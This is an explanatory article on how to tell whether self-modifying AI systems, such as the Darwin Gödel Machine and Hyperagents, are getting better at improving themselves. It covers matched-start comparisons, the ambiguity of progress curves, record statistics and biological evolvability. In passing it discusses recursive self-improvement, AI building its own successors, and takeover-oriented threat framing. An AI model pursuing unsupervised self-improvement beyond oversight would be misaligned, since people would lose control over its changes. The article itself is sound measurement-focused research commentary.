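# How to tell whether a self-modifying AI system is getting better at improving itself

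## What it means for an improvement process to improve

A self-modifying AI system is a program that rewrites parts of its own design, tests the result, and continues from the versions that do well. Recent systems use large language models to write the changes, and their scores on the tasks they practise usually go up. It is harder to tell from the outside whether such a system is also getting better at improving itself, because a procedure that never changes can keep finding improvements for a long time. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", an argument that depends on the design process improving along with the designs.

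### The parts of a self-modifying system

A coding agent, for example, takes a software repository and a description of a fault, and edits the files until the fault is gone. It uses a foundation model, which is a large trained model that reads and writes text. The harness is all the code that turns the model into an agent: prompts, tools, memory and a procedure for searching through possible solutions. Because the harness is ordinary source code, an agent that can repair other programs can also edit its own harness.

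*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that modify their own code. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round, an outer loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The loop then scores this child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The loop is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few children, but every archived agent has some chance, so a mediocre version can still become the ancestor of a good one.

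After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes listed in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) include a tool that shows a range of lines instead of a whole file, and a step that writes several candidate patches and ranks them. The weights of the foundation model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change.

The task agent is the part of a system that does the scored tasks. The improver is the part that proposes changes (some papers call it the meta agent or outer-loop agent). The evaluator is the set of tests and scoring rules that determine which changes stay. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one program serves as both task agent and improver. The design explicitly assumes that a better score on coding benchmarks means better coding, and that better coding means better self-modification.

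It is reasonable to assume that a coding agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, but this is doubtful for other agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which would not necessarily make it better at editing its own code. The paper also points out that one part of the earlier improver never changed: a handwritten step that looks over past results and tells the agent what to work on next. The newer system puts the task agent and the whole improver into one editable program, though much still stays fixed in both systems.

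| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Task agent's harness | Editable | Editable |
| Improver | Editable, except the step that sets the next instruction | Editable |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed |
| Archive rules and choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines "improver" broadly, as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. This definition is useful for describing a whole loop, but it can obscure which part of the loop got better. If scores rise faster after someone fixes a faulty test suite, the improver has improved under this definition, even though the part that proposes changes works as it did before.

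### First-order, second-order and recursive gain

A first-order gain is a rise in task performance. A second-order gain is a rise in the first-order gain that an improver produces from the same start, on the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. In that notation a later improver I′ shows a second-order gain over I if

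g(s, I′) − g(s, I) > 0.

The same s appears in both terms. This comparison has a matched start, meaning that both improvers begin with the same system, tasks and budget.

A hypothetical example shows why the matched start matters. Systems X and Y begin as copies of one coding agent that scores 40 points out of 100. Both gain 5 points in each of four rounds of 20 attempts and finish at 60, so their progress curves are identical. The improver from each 60-point version then gets 20 attempts to improve the original 40-point agent. (Where one program is both task agent and improver, the new agent edits the old agent's code.) X's latest improver raises the score by 5 points, the same as the first improver did, while Y's raises it by 9.

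So X has a second-order gain of zero and Y has one of 4 points. X's improver worked equally well all four times, each time building on its earlier results, and the later versions of X happened to be as easy to improve as the first. Y's improver got better, but the easy faults ran out, and the two effects cancelled. An improver that could add 9 points to the original agent added only 5 near the end.

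The figures of 5 and 9 are values of imp@k, a measure that Zhang and colleagues introduce in *Hyperagents*. An improver generates up to k agents from a starting agent, and imp@k is the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best of those generated. They freeze the improver during this process so that it cannot get better partway through.

To compare two improvers, both have to start from the same files, because agents with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example. Suppose two agents both score zero, but any improver would raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, their measured gains will differby 0.7 even though the improvers are equally good.

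Few tests have compared old and new improvers from matched starts, and the results so far vary. Liu and colleagues report two. In MetaRSI-v1, an updated improver added 7.2 points over the next stretch of work, while the old one added 4.9. That comparison excluded the resources used to produce the update, which were counted separately. The other test involved AIDE², a system that rewrites AI research agents, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). It compared the original improver with a research agent that AIDE² had discovered, using that agent as the improver, in three runs of 50 steps each. The two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, a difference too small to show which was better.

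A recursive gain is a second-order gain in a successor that its predecessor helped to produce. If a programmer had rewritten Y's improver, the extra 4 points would be just as real, but they wouldn't be a recursive gain because Y wouldn't have helped to produce them. Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formalizes this idea by requiring the successor to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer, or a larger one with the same resources.

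Showing that an improvement came from the predecessor requires a separate control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, proposes one. An improver produces two revised versions of itself from the same records of past repairs, one using the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and one without it. The informed version must produce better results than the uninformed one on new failures. It must also outperform the original improver, so a revision that changes nothing cannot pass. None of the robot studies in the review had isolated a gain of this kind.

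### A ladder of five claims

"The system is improving itself" can mean at least five different claims, and each needs its own comparison. In the table, held-out tasks are those that were not used to produce or select the system being tested.

| Claim | Comparison that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The system is better at its tasks | The new version against the original on held-out tasks, with the same computation per task |
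| Its improver is better | The new improver against the old one from a matched start, judged by how their successors do on held-out tasks |
| Its predecessor made the improver better | The same matched start, plus a control that removes the predecessor's contribution |
| This happens generation after generation | The same test and control for several successive improvers, with the total cost counted |
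| Progress is faster in calendar time | The time needed for advances of equal size, set against an estimate of the pace without the better improvers |

None of these claims implies the next. Task scores can rise a long way even if the improver never gets better. Programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves reached superhuman strength with fixed learning algorithms designed by people. AIDE², an example closer to the coding agent, kept accepting rewrites of its research agent during its main run, while the improver that wrote them did not change.

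An improver can get better without its predecessor's help, for instance when a laboratory gives it a newer foundation model. One recursive gain also does not guarantee a second, since the first redesign may have already fixed the improver's obvious faults.

It is also uncertain whether a better improver speeds up progress in calendar time, because the remaining problems get harder and each generation may need longer experiments than the last. In the MetaRSI-v1 comparison, the path with the updated improver gained 26.2 points over five stretches, while the other path gained 20.7. The gain per stretch shrank on both paths, though more slowly with the updated improver.

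A company's research can speed up because it bought more chips or hired more people, even if its improvers are no better than last year's. An improver can also get better while task scores stay the same. If the coding agent changes how it reads its failure logs, for example, the benefit appears only at the next revision. Chen and colleagues use a slightly different list of five claims, which they call "distinct rather than nested", and conclude that a study needs separate evidence for each one it makes. A loop with a fixed improver can satisfy the two claims about reliability on their list, which are that gains accumulate from round to round and that they recur when the whole loop runs again from the beginning.

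Most studies have not made the comparison that the second claim in the table requires. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies found by searching for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, and 4 matched both the starting point and the budget. A second coder independently classified the comparisons and agreed with the first on the type of design in 81% of cases, so the count of 4 may be slightly off, but it would still be far below 26.

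### Where the question came from

Good's argument concerned machines that design machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into machine learning with his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. He acknowledged that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and attributed this to the computers of the day.

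A decade later there was a working criterion. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, built learners that could alter their own behaviour, including the part that governed further alterations. From time to time an algorithm looked back and undid every change that faster reward had not followed. If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and the surviving changes date from t₁, t₂ and so on, then the algorithm enforces

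R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The test requires the average reward since each surviving change to be higher than the average since the previous surviving change. An early change gets credit for reward gained through later changes, which is a good way to account for groundwork. But the learner has only one run and never returns to its starting point, so it could pass just by moving into an easier part of its environment.

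Schmidhuber's 2003 report *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, so it doesn't need empirical evidence of improvement. Zhang and colleagues borrowed the name for their coding agent but replaced the proofs with benchmark scores, because in practice nobody can prove that a given change to an AI system will help. This raises the question of what the scores show.

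### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) a specific meaning. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. This is close to a recursive gain. The phrase has since become very popular and much vaguer. Chen and colleagues found 173 papers with it or a close variant in the title or abstract up to mid-October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since September 1. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, joked that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence) after the company published an essay that used the abbreviation without spelling it out.

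One source of confusion is that definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether the improver has to get better. Li and colleagues don't require this. They say the term may include any iterative process in which a system improves its own future performance, so the invented system X qualifies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires the system to revise its improver, and reserves the top grade of its scale for cases where someone has verified that the revised improver is better.

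People also disagree about how much human involvement the phrase allows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies it to whole research operations in which people, AI agents and automated tests work together, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. It adds the word "autonomous" when AI systems do most of the work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) requires an AI system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported the company's message with a looser description, "AI systems build, test and improve themselves", which a reader could fairly apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

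*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts self-improvement as open-ended only when it runs in a closed loop that also rewrites its own standard for what is better. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys describe systems that don't meet this definition. In most of them, an automatic signal guides the changes and a person audits the results.

Autonomy and second-order gain can occur independently. A loop with no people in it might run for a year without its improver getting any better, while an improver might get better each month in a laboratory where engineers approve every change. Evidence that people have left the loop is therefore no substitute for comparing improvers from a matched start.

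## What a progress curve can and cannot show

The simplest test is to plot a system's scores over time and check whether they are rising faster than before, which requires no matched start. The slope of the curve depends on how good the system is at improving itself, but also on how hard the next improvement is to find. An upward bend may therefore mean that improvements have become easier to find, not that there has been a second-order gain. Likewise, the curve may flatten despite a second-order gain if improvements have become harder to find.

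### Improver quality and remaining difficulty

Let P be performance and t be time. A simple model of progress is

dP/dt = I(t) × h(P).

The slope of a progress curve is the product of I(t), the quality of the improver at time t, and h(P), how easy further gains are at performance P. Anyone can measure the slope, but it doesn't determine I or h separately. A gain of 5 points per round could come from an ordinary improver when gains are easy or an excellent one when they are hard.

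Systems X and Y, the two invented coding agents with identical curves, fit this model. The value of h is set to 1 for the 40-point agent that both started from. X's improver has I = 5 throughout, and h stays at 1. The value of I for Y's improver rises from 5 to 9 while h falls to about 5/9, so Y also gains 5 points per round.

A constant improver can account for any curve that keeps rising, because the model fits perfectly when I is 1 and h equals the observed slope at each level of performance. An improver whose I doubles every week fits equally well with a different h. Plotting the run in finer detail doesn't separate I from h, because a rising curve passes each level of performance only once. Separating them requires a second improver working from the same level.

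When h is falling, the curve steepens only if I grows by a larger percentage. If h falls by 10% a month, the curve flattens even if the improver gets 6% better each month. A fixed improver can produce a steepening curve if h rises for a while, for instance because one repair lets the agent attempt a new class of tasks.

In practice, h often falls steeply. *Rehearse* (2026) examined logs from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, and found that 70% of the agent's changes helped in the first two iterations of a run, compared with 43% from the sixth iteration on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If unhelpful changes are counted as zero gain, the average gain per proposed change fell about twentyfold. If difficulty alone caused that fall, an improver that became ten times better during the run would still have shown shrinking gains.

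Agents with fixed search strategies can also make their gains early. In *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, Autoresearch and AIDE found their first improvements soonest and built up their gains fastest. Biologists see the fitness gains of bacteria slow in a similar way. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that a system has become worse at improving itself.

Even a perfect measurement of I would not show why it rose. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses an equation of nearly the same form but splits I into a baseline, which depends on people, money and computing power, and feedback, which is the help that existing AI gives to further research. The feedback amplifies itself when a small rise in capability raises research productivity by a larger percentage than the growing difficulty lowers it. A higher baseline speeds up progress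 but does not affect whether this condition holds.

Burtsev concludes that fast growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence of self-amplification. In one simulated scenario, the feedback stayed below the threshold for self-amplification, yet the system reached a distant capability level after 74 years instead of 96. A feedback loop just above the threshold can also be almost impossible to notice. With Burtsev's illustrative starting values, a loop 10% above the threshold would take nearly 90 years to double a small head start.

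The baseline matters most when the horizontal axis is calendar time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a sudden increase in training or experimental compute could explain a bend in a progress trend, and suggests checking for such an increase before crediting AI. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still accelerate under those conditions if enough people work in parallel and share what they learn. Plotting scores against total computation or number of attempts removes some of this ambiguity, but it does not change h.

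### The choice of scale

The vertical axis causes trouble too. Suppose an invented improver removes 10% of a system's remaining errors at every step, starting from 50% accuracy. It never gets better or worse, but its gains in accuracy shrink because it has fewer errors to work on. If E is the error rate, then after n steps

ln Eₙ = ln E₀ + n ln 0.9,

which is a straight line. The same run slows down in accuracy and keeps a constant pace in log error.

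A second hypothetical improver also removes 10% of the remaining errors at the first step, but this share rises by one percentage point at each step, reaching 19% at the tenth. Its accuracy curve still flattens, even though it has become nearly twice as good at removing errors.

| Step | Fixed improver: points gained | Fixed improver: fall in log error | Better each step: points gained | Better each step: fall in log error |
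|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.105 | 5.0 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.105 | 2.4 | 0.211 |

Log error distinguishes these two improvers only because the example assumes that a fixed improver removes a constant share of errors, which nobody knows to be true of a real one. Any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line on some scale, so calling progress "accelerating" means little unless the scale was chosen for reasons independent of the curve.

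Benchmarks distort progress in both directions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from 38 benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each follows an S-shaped function of its capability. On a benchmark of difficulty D, a model of capability C scores

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α controls how spread out the difficulty of the tasks is. Take α = 1 and let C rise by one unit a year, starting four units below D. The score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. Over the next four years it goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, which looks like stagnation. Capability rose at the same pace for all eight years.

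Their method estimates C from many overlapping benchmarks, so that no single S-curve dominates. It does not show whether equal steps in C are equally hard to achieve. Burtsev proposes a more concrete scale, the logarithm of how many times cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Each halving of the cost then counts as the same amount of progress, though later halvings may be harder to achieve.

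### Records without a better improver

Many self-modifying systems report the best version found so far, so their curves can only stay level or go up. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can forecast such runs, describes the typical curve of a research agent as a staircase with long flat stretches and rare jumps. Chance alone can produce this pattern, so a jump does not by itself show that the system is learning how to improve.

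Suppose an improver makes 100 attempts, and the score of each is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, so this improver cannot be getting better. Call an attempt a record if it beats all the earlier ones. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the classic argument for how often this happens. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the nth draw has a 1/n chance of being a record. The second attempt has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The expected number of records after the first attempt is

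1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Whether one attempt sets a record is independent of whether another does, so the variances add. The kth attempt contributes 1/k − 1/k², for a total variance of about 3.55 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter as long as there are no ties.

Four accepted improvements in 100 attempts are therefore about what an improver that learns nothing would produce, and eight are only two standard deviations above that. The timing is just as misleading, because such an improver is expected to produce nearly half of its accepted improvements in the first ten attempts and has an even chance of producing none in the last 50. Someone watching this run would probably think the improver had made rapid progress and then become unable to find more improvements.

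Real agents usually build on their best version instead of starting afresh. This tends to produce more records, but that can happen without the agent getting better at improving itself. Krug reviews the case where the average score rises at a steady rate, and the chance of a new record stops falling and settles at a constant level. With a Gumbel distribution, for example, if the average rises by a tenth of the distribution's scale per attempt, about one attempt in ten sets a record for as long as the rise continues.

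Making more attempts has a similar effect. If a laboratory doubles the number of attempts each round, about half of all attempts so far belong to the latest round, so every round has about an even chance of setting a record. Records also become more common if the attempts become more varied, even if their average stays the same. That case is harder to classify, because the best of k attempts tends to be higher when the attempts vary more, which can raise the improver's imp@k.

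The statistician Yang used this kind of calculation to test whether population growth could explain how often Olympic records fall. Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8% between one Games and the next, which by Krug's formula gives each Games about a 7% chance of a new record in a given event. Records fell more often than that, so something besides population growth had to be contributing, but the calculation doesn't show whether it was better training or better equipment. Similarly, if a self-modifying system beat its null model, it could still be unclear whether the improver had got better or had only kept building on its own results. Some of its records might also be lucky measurements.

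### The curves of an agent that revises its own search

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed records of an agent that rewrites its search procedure while it works. The agent had up to 100 attempts at each of 21 problems, which included programming contests, code for graphics processors and geometric puzzles. Between batches, it could change how it chose programs to build on, what instructions it gave the workers that wrote new programs, and which diagnostic tools it used. It made its first revision after a median of four attempts. On 14 of the 21 problems, at least 70% of the total gain came after that revision.

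This is weaker evidence that the revisions helped than it may seem, because a revision after four attempts leaves up to 96 still to come. Under the null model, with the starting program as the first draw, about 70% of the expected records also come after the fourth attempt. The match is only suggestive, since the null figure counts records and the published one measures points gained. Ahmed and colleagues ran each task once, with many revisions building on one another, and they state that the timing does not identify what caused the gains.

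The share of the gain that followed the first revision also depended heavily on the task. It was 1% for packing circles into a square and 100% for LayerNorm, a graphics-processor task. The circle-packing run began with a poor arrangement, in which the radii added up to 0.96. The sum reached 2.60 within three attempts and finished at 2.635, so almost nothing was left to gain by the time the agent revised itself. The difference between the tasks reflects the starting program much more than the quality of the revisions.

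Some plateaus ended soon after a revision. On a problem about placing points in a triangle, for example, the record stood for 35 attempts until the agent changed how it allotted computing time to new candidates. However, long plateaus are normal in the null model, and the agent made 12 revisions during that run. If the revisions were evenly spaced, any jump after the first one would have come within about eight attempts of a revision.

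The LayerNorm records are more convincing, mostly because of the logs rather than the curve. The agent traced seven of its first eight failures to a single rule about how the code imported a software library. After finding the rule, it produced a program that ran 16 times as fast as the reference version. Because the logs show the specific fault, it is easy to see why later attempts stopped failing. Measuring how much the revision added would still require another run without it.

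Organon also beat the best competing system by 20.5% in average score on ten programming-contest tasks, when both used the same foundation model and the same maximum number of attempts. That result is for Organon as a whole, including its initial design. Isolating the revisions' contribution would require repeated runs and controlled removals, which Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work.

### The success-story algorithm

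The success-story algorithm, which undid unhelpful changes in the self-modifying learners of 1997, also had only a single trajectory to go on. Before each change, the learner saves its old settings on a stack. At a checkpoint, the algorithm takes the start of the most recent surviving set of changes, t′, and the start of the set before it, t″, and tests whether

(R(t) − R(t′))/(t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″))/(t − t″),

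where R(t) is again the total reward. If the inequality holds, the changes stay. If it fails, the algorithm restores the settings from before t′ and repeats the test on the next set down. The last surviving set has to beat the average over the learner's whole life. Repeated tests of this kind enforce the chain of rising averages described earlier.

For example, suppose a learner earns 10 units of reward in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. It earns 20 units in the next 100 hours, makes change B, and earns 30 in the 100 hours after that. At hour 300, its average reward per hour is 0.20 over its lifetime, 0.25 since A and 0.30 since B, so the algorithm keeps both changes. The learner then earns only 5 units in the next 100 hours. The average since B falls to 0.175, below the 0.183 since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because the average since A is still above the lifetime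 average of 0.1625.

The algorithm does more than check whether the latest score is the highest. Its averages include time spent on learning, and it re-examines old changes, whereas a best-so-far rule never re-examines a record once it is set.

But easier tasks could have produced the 10, 20 and 30 units without any help from A or B, because the average reward since a change mixes I and h just as the slope of a curve does. The algorithm can also discard changes that did help. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, it can satisfy the criterion only by keeping no changes.

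Easier tasks cannot explain the progress in one experiment, because the tasks got harder. The learner had to compute a series of five functions, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸, and it was given harder ones as it earned reward faster. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the last one almost perfectly. By then, only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications were still in force.

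Another experiment tested the success-story algorithm directly, using a program that searched a maze for routes to a growing set of goals and raised the probability of instructions that had worked before. Without the algorithm, the program needed 1.82 million steps in total at its best learning rate, keeping what it had learned as the goals changed. When the algorithm could undo its changes, the program needed 873,000. So the criterion helped discard bad changes, even though it could not determine why reward had risen or fallen.

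*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) explains that early self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that foundation models have made useful changes much easier to find. Judging a change from a single trajectory is no easier with these models. A modern agent that keeps a revision because its scores went up afterwards makes the same inference as the 1997 learner, often with fewer checks.

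### When a curve is useful

Every run produces a progress curve, so curves take almost no extra work to obtain, and they can settle some arguments. If someone claims that a system's progress is accelerating on a particular scale, a straight or flattening curve on that scale refutes the claim, though the improver may still have got better, as Y's did. An upward bend supports the claim for the period it covers. Liu and colleagues warn against extrapolating much beyond that period, because testing may come to require more resources.

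A curve can also help to decide whether a controlled comparison is worth paying for. This works best with a complete log, including failed attempts, because a null model can then estimate how many records luck and extra attempts would have produced. EdgeBench, one of the collections used in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, publishes only the running best of each run, which leaves out most of the data required for that estimate. If the actual number of records is close to the estimate, there is little reason to pay for a comparison. The case for one is stronger if the number is much higher and computation did not increase.

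Running a frozen improver several times on the same tasks is better still. Those runs show how quickly gains normally shrink at each level of performance, so they give a rough estimate of h. A self-modifying system whose gains stay well above the frozen improver's at the same levels is a good candidate for a matched-start test.

Even a careful search for acceleration can produce many false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested a method that fits a trend with a single bend to simulated benchmark data and compares the slopes before and after the bend. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would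 be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, and the same caution applies to apparent acceleration in companies' benchmark scores.

The follow-up has to measure something other than the slope. Burtsev suggests separately estimating how much a rise in AI research ability increases the productivity of the next development cycle and how quickly research gets harder as capability advances.

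## How biologists measure the capacity to evolve

Since the 1990s, biologists have tried to measure how well organisms can adapt, as distinct from how much they have already adapted. They call this capacity evolvability: the ability of a population or lineage (an organism and its descendants) to produce heritable variation that selection can act on. A population may adapt quickly because it is highly evolvable, or because it has just moved to a place where many changes would help, so the pace of adaptation is as ambiguous as the slope of a progress curve. Biologists who work with bacteria can do more than track this pace, because they can freeze the bacteria, thaw them years later, and let them evolve again.

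### Variation and the propensity to vary

In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) distinguish variation from variability, which biologists had often treated as the same thing. Variation is the differences that exist among the members of a population, while variability is the propensity to vary. They compare variability to solubility, which describes how a substance would behave in a solvent, even while it is dry. A flask of genetically identical bacteria contains no genetic variation, but the bacteria may still be very good at producing useful mutations.

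Variability depends on how changes in genes translate into changes in the organism, which biologists call the genotype-phenotype map. When researchers switched on a single fruit fly gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong tissues, complete eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. One genetic change can therefore produce a whole eye in a new place with its parts in working order. Wagner and Altenberg call this kind of design modular and expect it to increase evolvability, because a change that improves one function is less likely to damage another.

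Biologists can rarely swap one genotype-phenotype map for another to see what difference it makes, but programmers can. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by mutating their code at random and selecting the better ones. This failed because the mutations scrambled what the programs did. Koza later also used random changes and selection, but he exchanged whole branches of the programs' structure. His programs could survive these changes, and he evolved some that did well on complex tasks.

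On this view, an organism is evolvable as long as random mutations have some chance of helping, and they don't have to aim at improvement. Wagner and Altenberg give the example of monkeys, which are far more likely to produce a verse of Shakespeare with typewriters than with pencils because a typewriter at least produces letters.

### The response to selection

The most common statistical measure of evolvability comes from an equation that predicts how much traits will change under selection. It is called the Lande equation:

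Δz = Gβ.

Here z is a list of average trait values, such as body length and number of eggs, and Δz is the expected change in one generation. The selection gradient β describes how much fitness, or success in leaving offspring, rises with each trait. The matrix G contains the additive genetic variance of each trait, which measures the differences that parents predictably pass on to their offspring. It also contains covariances, which measure how inherited differences in one trait go along with differences in another.

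For a single trait, the equation becomes Δz = V_A β, where V_A is the additive genetic variance. V_A is the response per unit of selection, much as a second-order comparison looks at the gain per fixed budget. However, its units are the square of the trait's units, so it can't be used to compare a length with a weight. In 1992 Houle proposed dividing it by the square of the trait's average:

I_A = V_A / z².

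Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, interpret I_A as the proportional change in the trait per generation when selection on it is as strong as selection on fitness itself. At that strength, a 1% increase in the trait brings a 1% increase in fitness.

Suppose the leaves of a plant are 50 mm long on average, with an additive genetic variance of 9.25 mm². Then I_A is 9.25/2,500, or 0.37%. Under selection of that strength, the leaves would get 0.37% longer per generation, and their length would double in about 187 generations (ln 2/0.0037) if I_A stayed constant. An I_A of 0.37% is typical. It is the median of 2,656 estimates for many kinds of traits, in a table that Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Evolvability*.

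When selection acts on several traits, the response may go partly in an unwanted direction. Hansen and Houle count only the part that goes in the direction of selection:

e(β) = β′Gβ / |β|².

They also define conditional evolvability, which is the evolvability that remains when selection holds the other traits in place. Suppose two traits each have an I_A of 1%, with a covariance of 0.8%. The first trait has an evolvability of 1% on its own, but only 0.36% if the second has to stay the same. Soybean breeders face this problem when they try to raise both the protein and the oil content of the seeds. An AI agent that can become more accurate only by costing more to run would face it too.

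Many biologists use heritability instead. This is h² = V_A/V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait, including differences due to the environment. The two measures can rank traits in opposite orders, as these medians from Pélabon and colleagues' table show:

| Trait | Heritability | Evolvability (I_A) | Generations to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and other linear sizes | 0.40 | 0.10% | 715 |
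| Longevity | 0.11 | 0.81% | 86 |
| Fertility | 0.25 | 2.28% | 30 |
| Fitness | 0.02 | 1.28% | 54 |

Length is 20 times as evolvable as fitness when measured by heritability, but fitness is about 13 times as evolvable as length when measured by I_A. Fitness has plenty of additive variance, but its heritability is tiny because its total variance is so large. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, compare heritability to a rubber ruler that stretches when it measures something large. They collected 1,465 pairs of estimates of the two measures and found that one explained only about 1.3% of the variation in the other.

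The choice of measure still affects results. *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species* (Zijmers, Abson and colleagues, 2026) found that plants had much higher evolvability than animals, but their heritability was unexceptional. Biologists also disagree about whether to abandon heritability. Arnold favoured it in a 2023 textbook, and Hansen, Holstad and colleagues published a rebuttal, *On The Importance Of Scale In Evolutionary Quantitative Genetics* (2024). Dividing by the average only makes sense for traits with a meaningful zero, so it works for length but not for a plant's flowering date. It is doubtful for benchmark scores too, since an agent may score zero only because every task was slightly too hard.

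I_A has a more basic limitation, because it measures variation and not variability. It helps predict change over a few generations, but over longer periods the supply of new mutations and the genotype-phenotype map matter more. A population that starts from one bacterial cell has an I_A near zero no matter how well it can adapt, so letting it evolve may be the best way to measure its evolvability.

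### Replaying evolution from frozen bacteria

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing in the laboratory since 1988. The bacteria reproduce asexually, so lineages compete without mixing their genes. Lenski (2017) describes a frozen "fossil record" that includes the ancestors and samples taken every 100 or 500 generations.

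Woods, Barrick and colleagues, in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), thawed a sample from generation 500 of one population. They already knew that bacteria with particular mutations in two places, *topA* and *rbs*, would later take over. They called the bacteria with both mutations "eventual winners" and the rest "eventual losers", and picked two clones of each for closer study. (A clone here is a stock grown from a single cell.)

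All four clones were 13% to 23% fitter than the original ancestor. But the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, and with that disadvantage they would have gone extinct in about 350 generations. Their descendants might have acquired a very good mutation just in time, by luck. Or the eventual winners might have had more potential to adapt, in which case they should tend to win if evolution ran again.

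To find out, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each clone. All 40 evolved separately under the original conditions for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted. Each population began as a mixture of two versions of its clone that differed only in a harmless marker. When a beneficial mutation spread, the version carrying it became more common, so the researchers could estimate how beneficial the first successful mutations were.

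Those first mutations raised the winners' fitness by 1.8 percentage points more than the losers', but the winners were still about 4.5% behind. At the end, the researchers picked one random clone from each population and had the winners' descendants compete against the losers'. The winners' descendants were now 2.1% fitter on average (p = 0.024), though Woods and colleagues stress that some of the losers' descendants still beat some of the winners'.

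The most likely genetic explanation involves *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others. A *spoT* mutation that arose in the original population raised fitness by about 9% when researchers put it into the ancestor. In the replays, 6 of the winners' 20 final clones had *spoT* mutations and none of the losers' 20 did. If six mutations landed at random among the 40 clones, all six would fall in the same group about 2% of the time.

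Woods and colleagues then tested this explanation by inserting the original *spoT* mutation into a winner and a loser. It gave the winner a large benefit and the loser no significant one. Both types had a *topA* mutation, at neighbouring positions in the same protein. Further tests showed that the losers' version, which had given them a quick improvement, removed most or all of the benefit of *spoT*. This is probably only part of the explanation, since most of the winners' populations had no *spoT* mutations.

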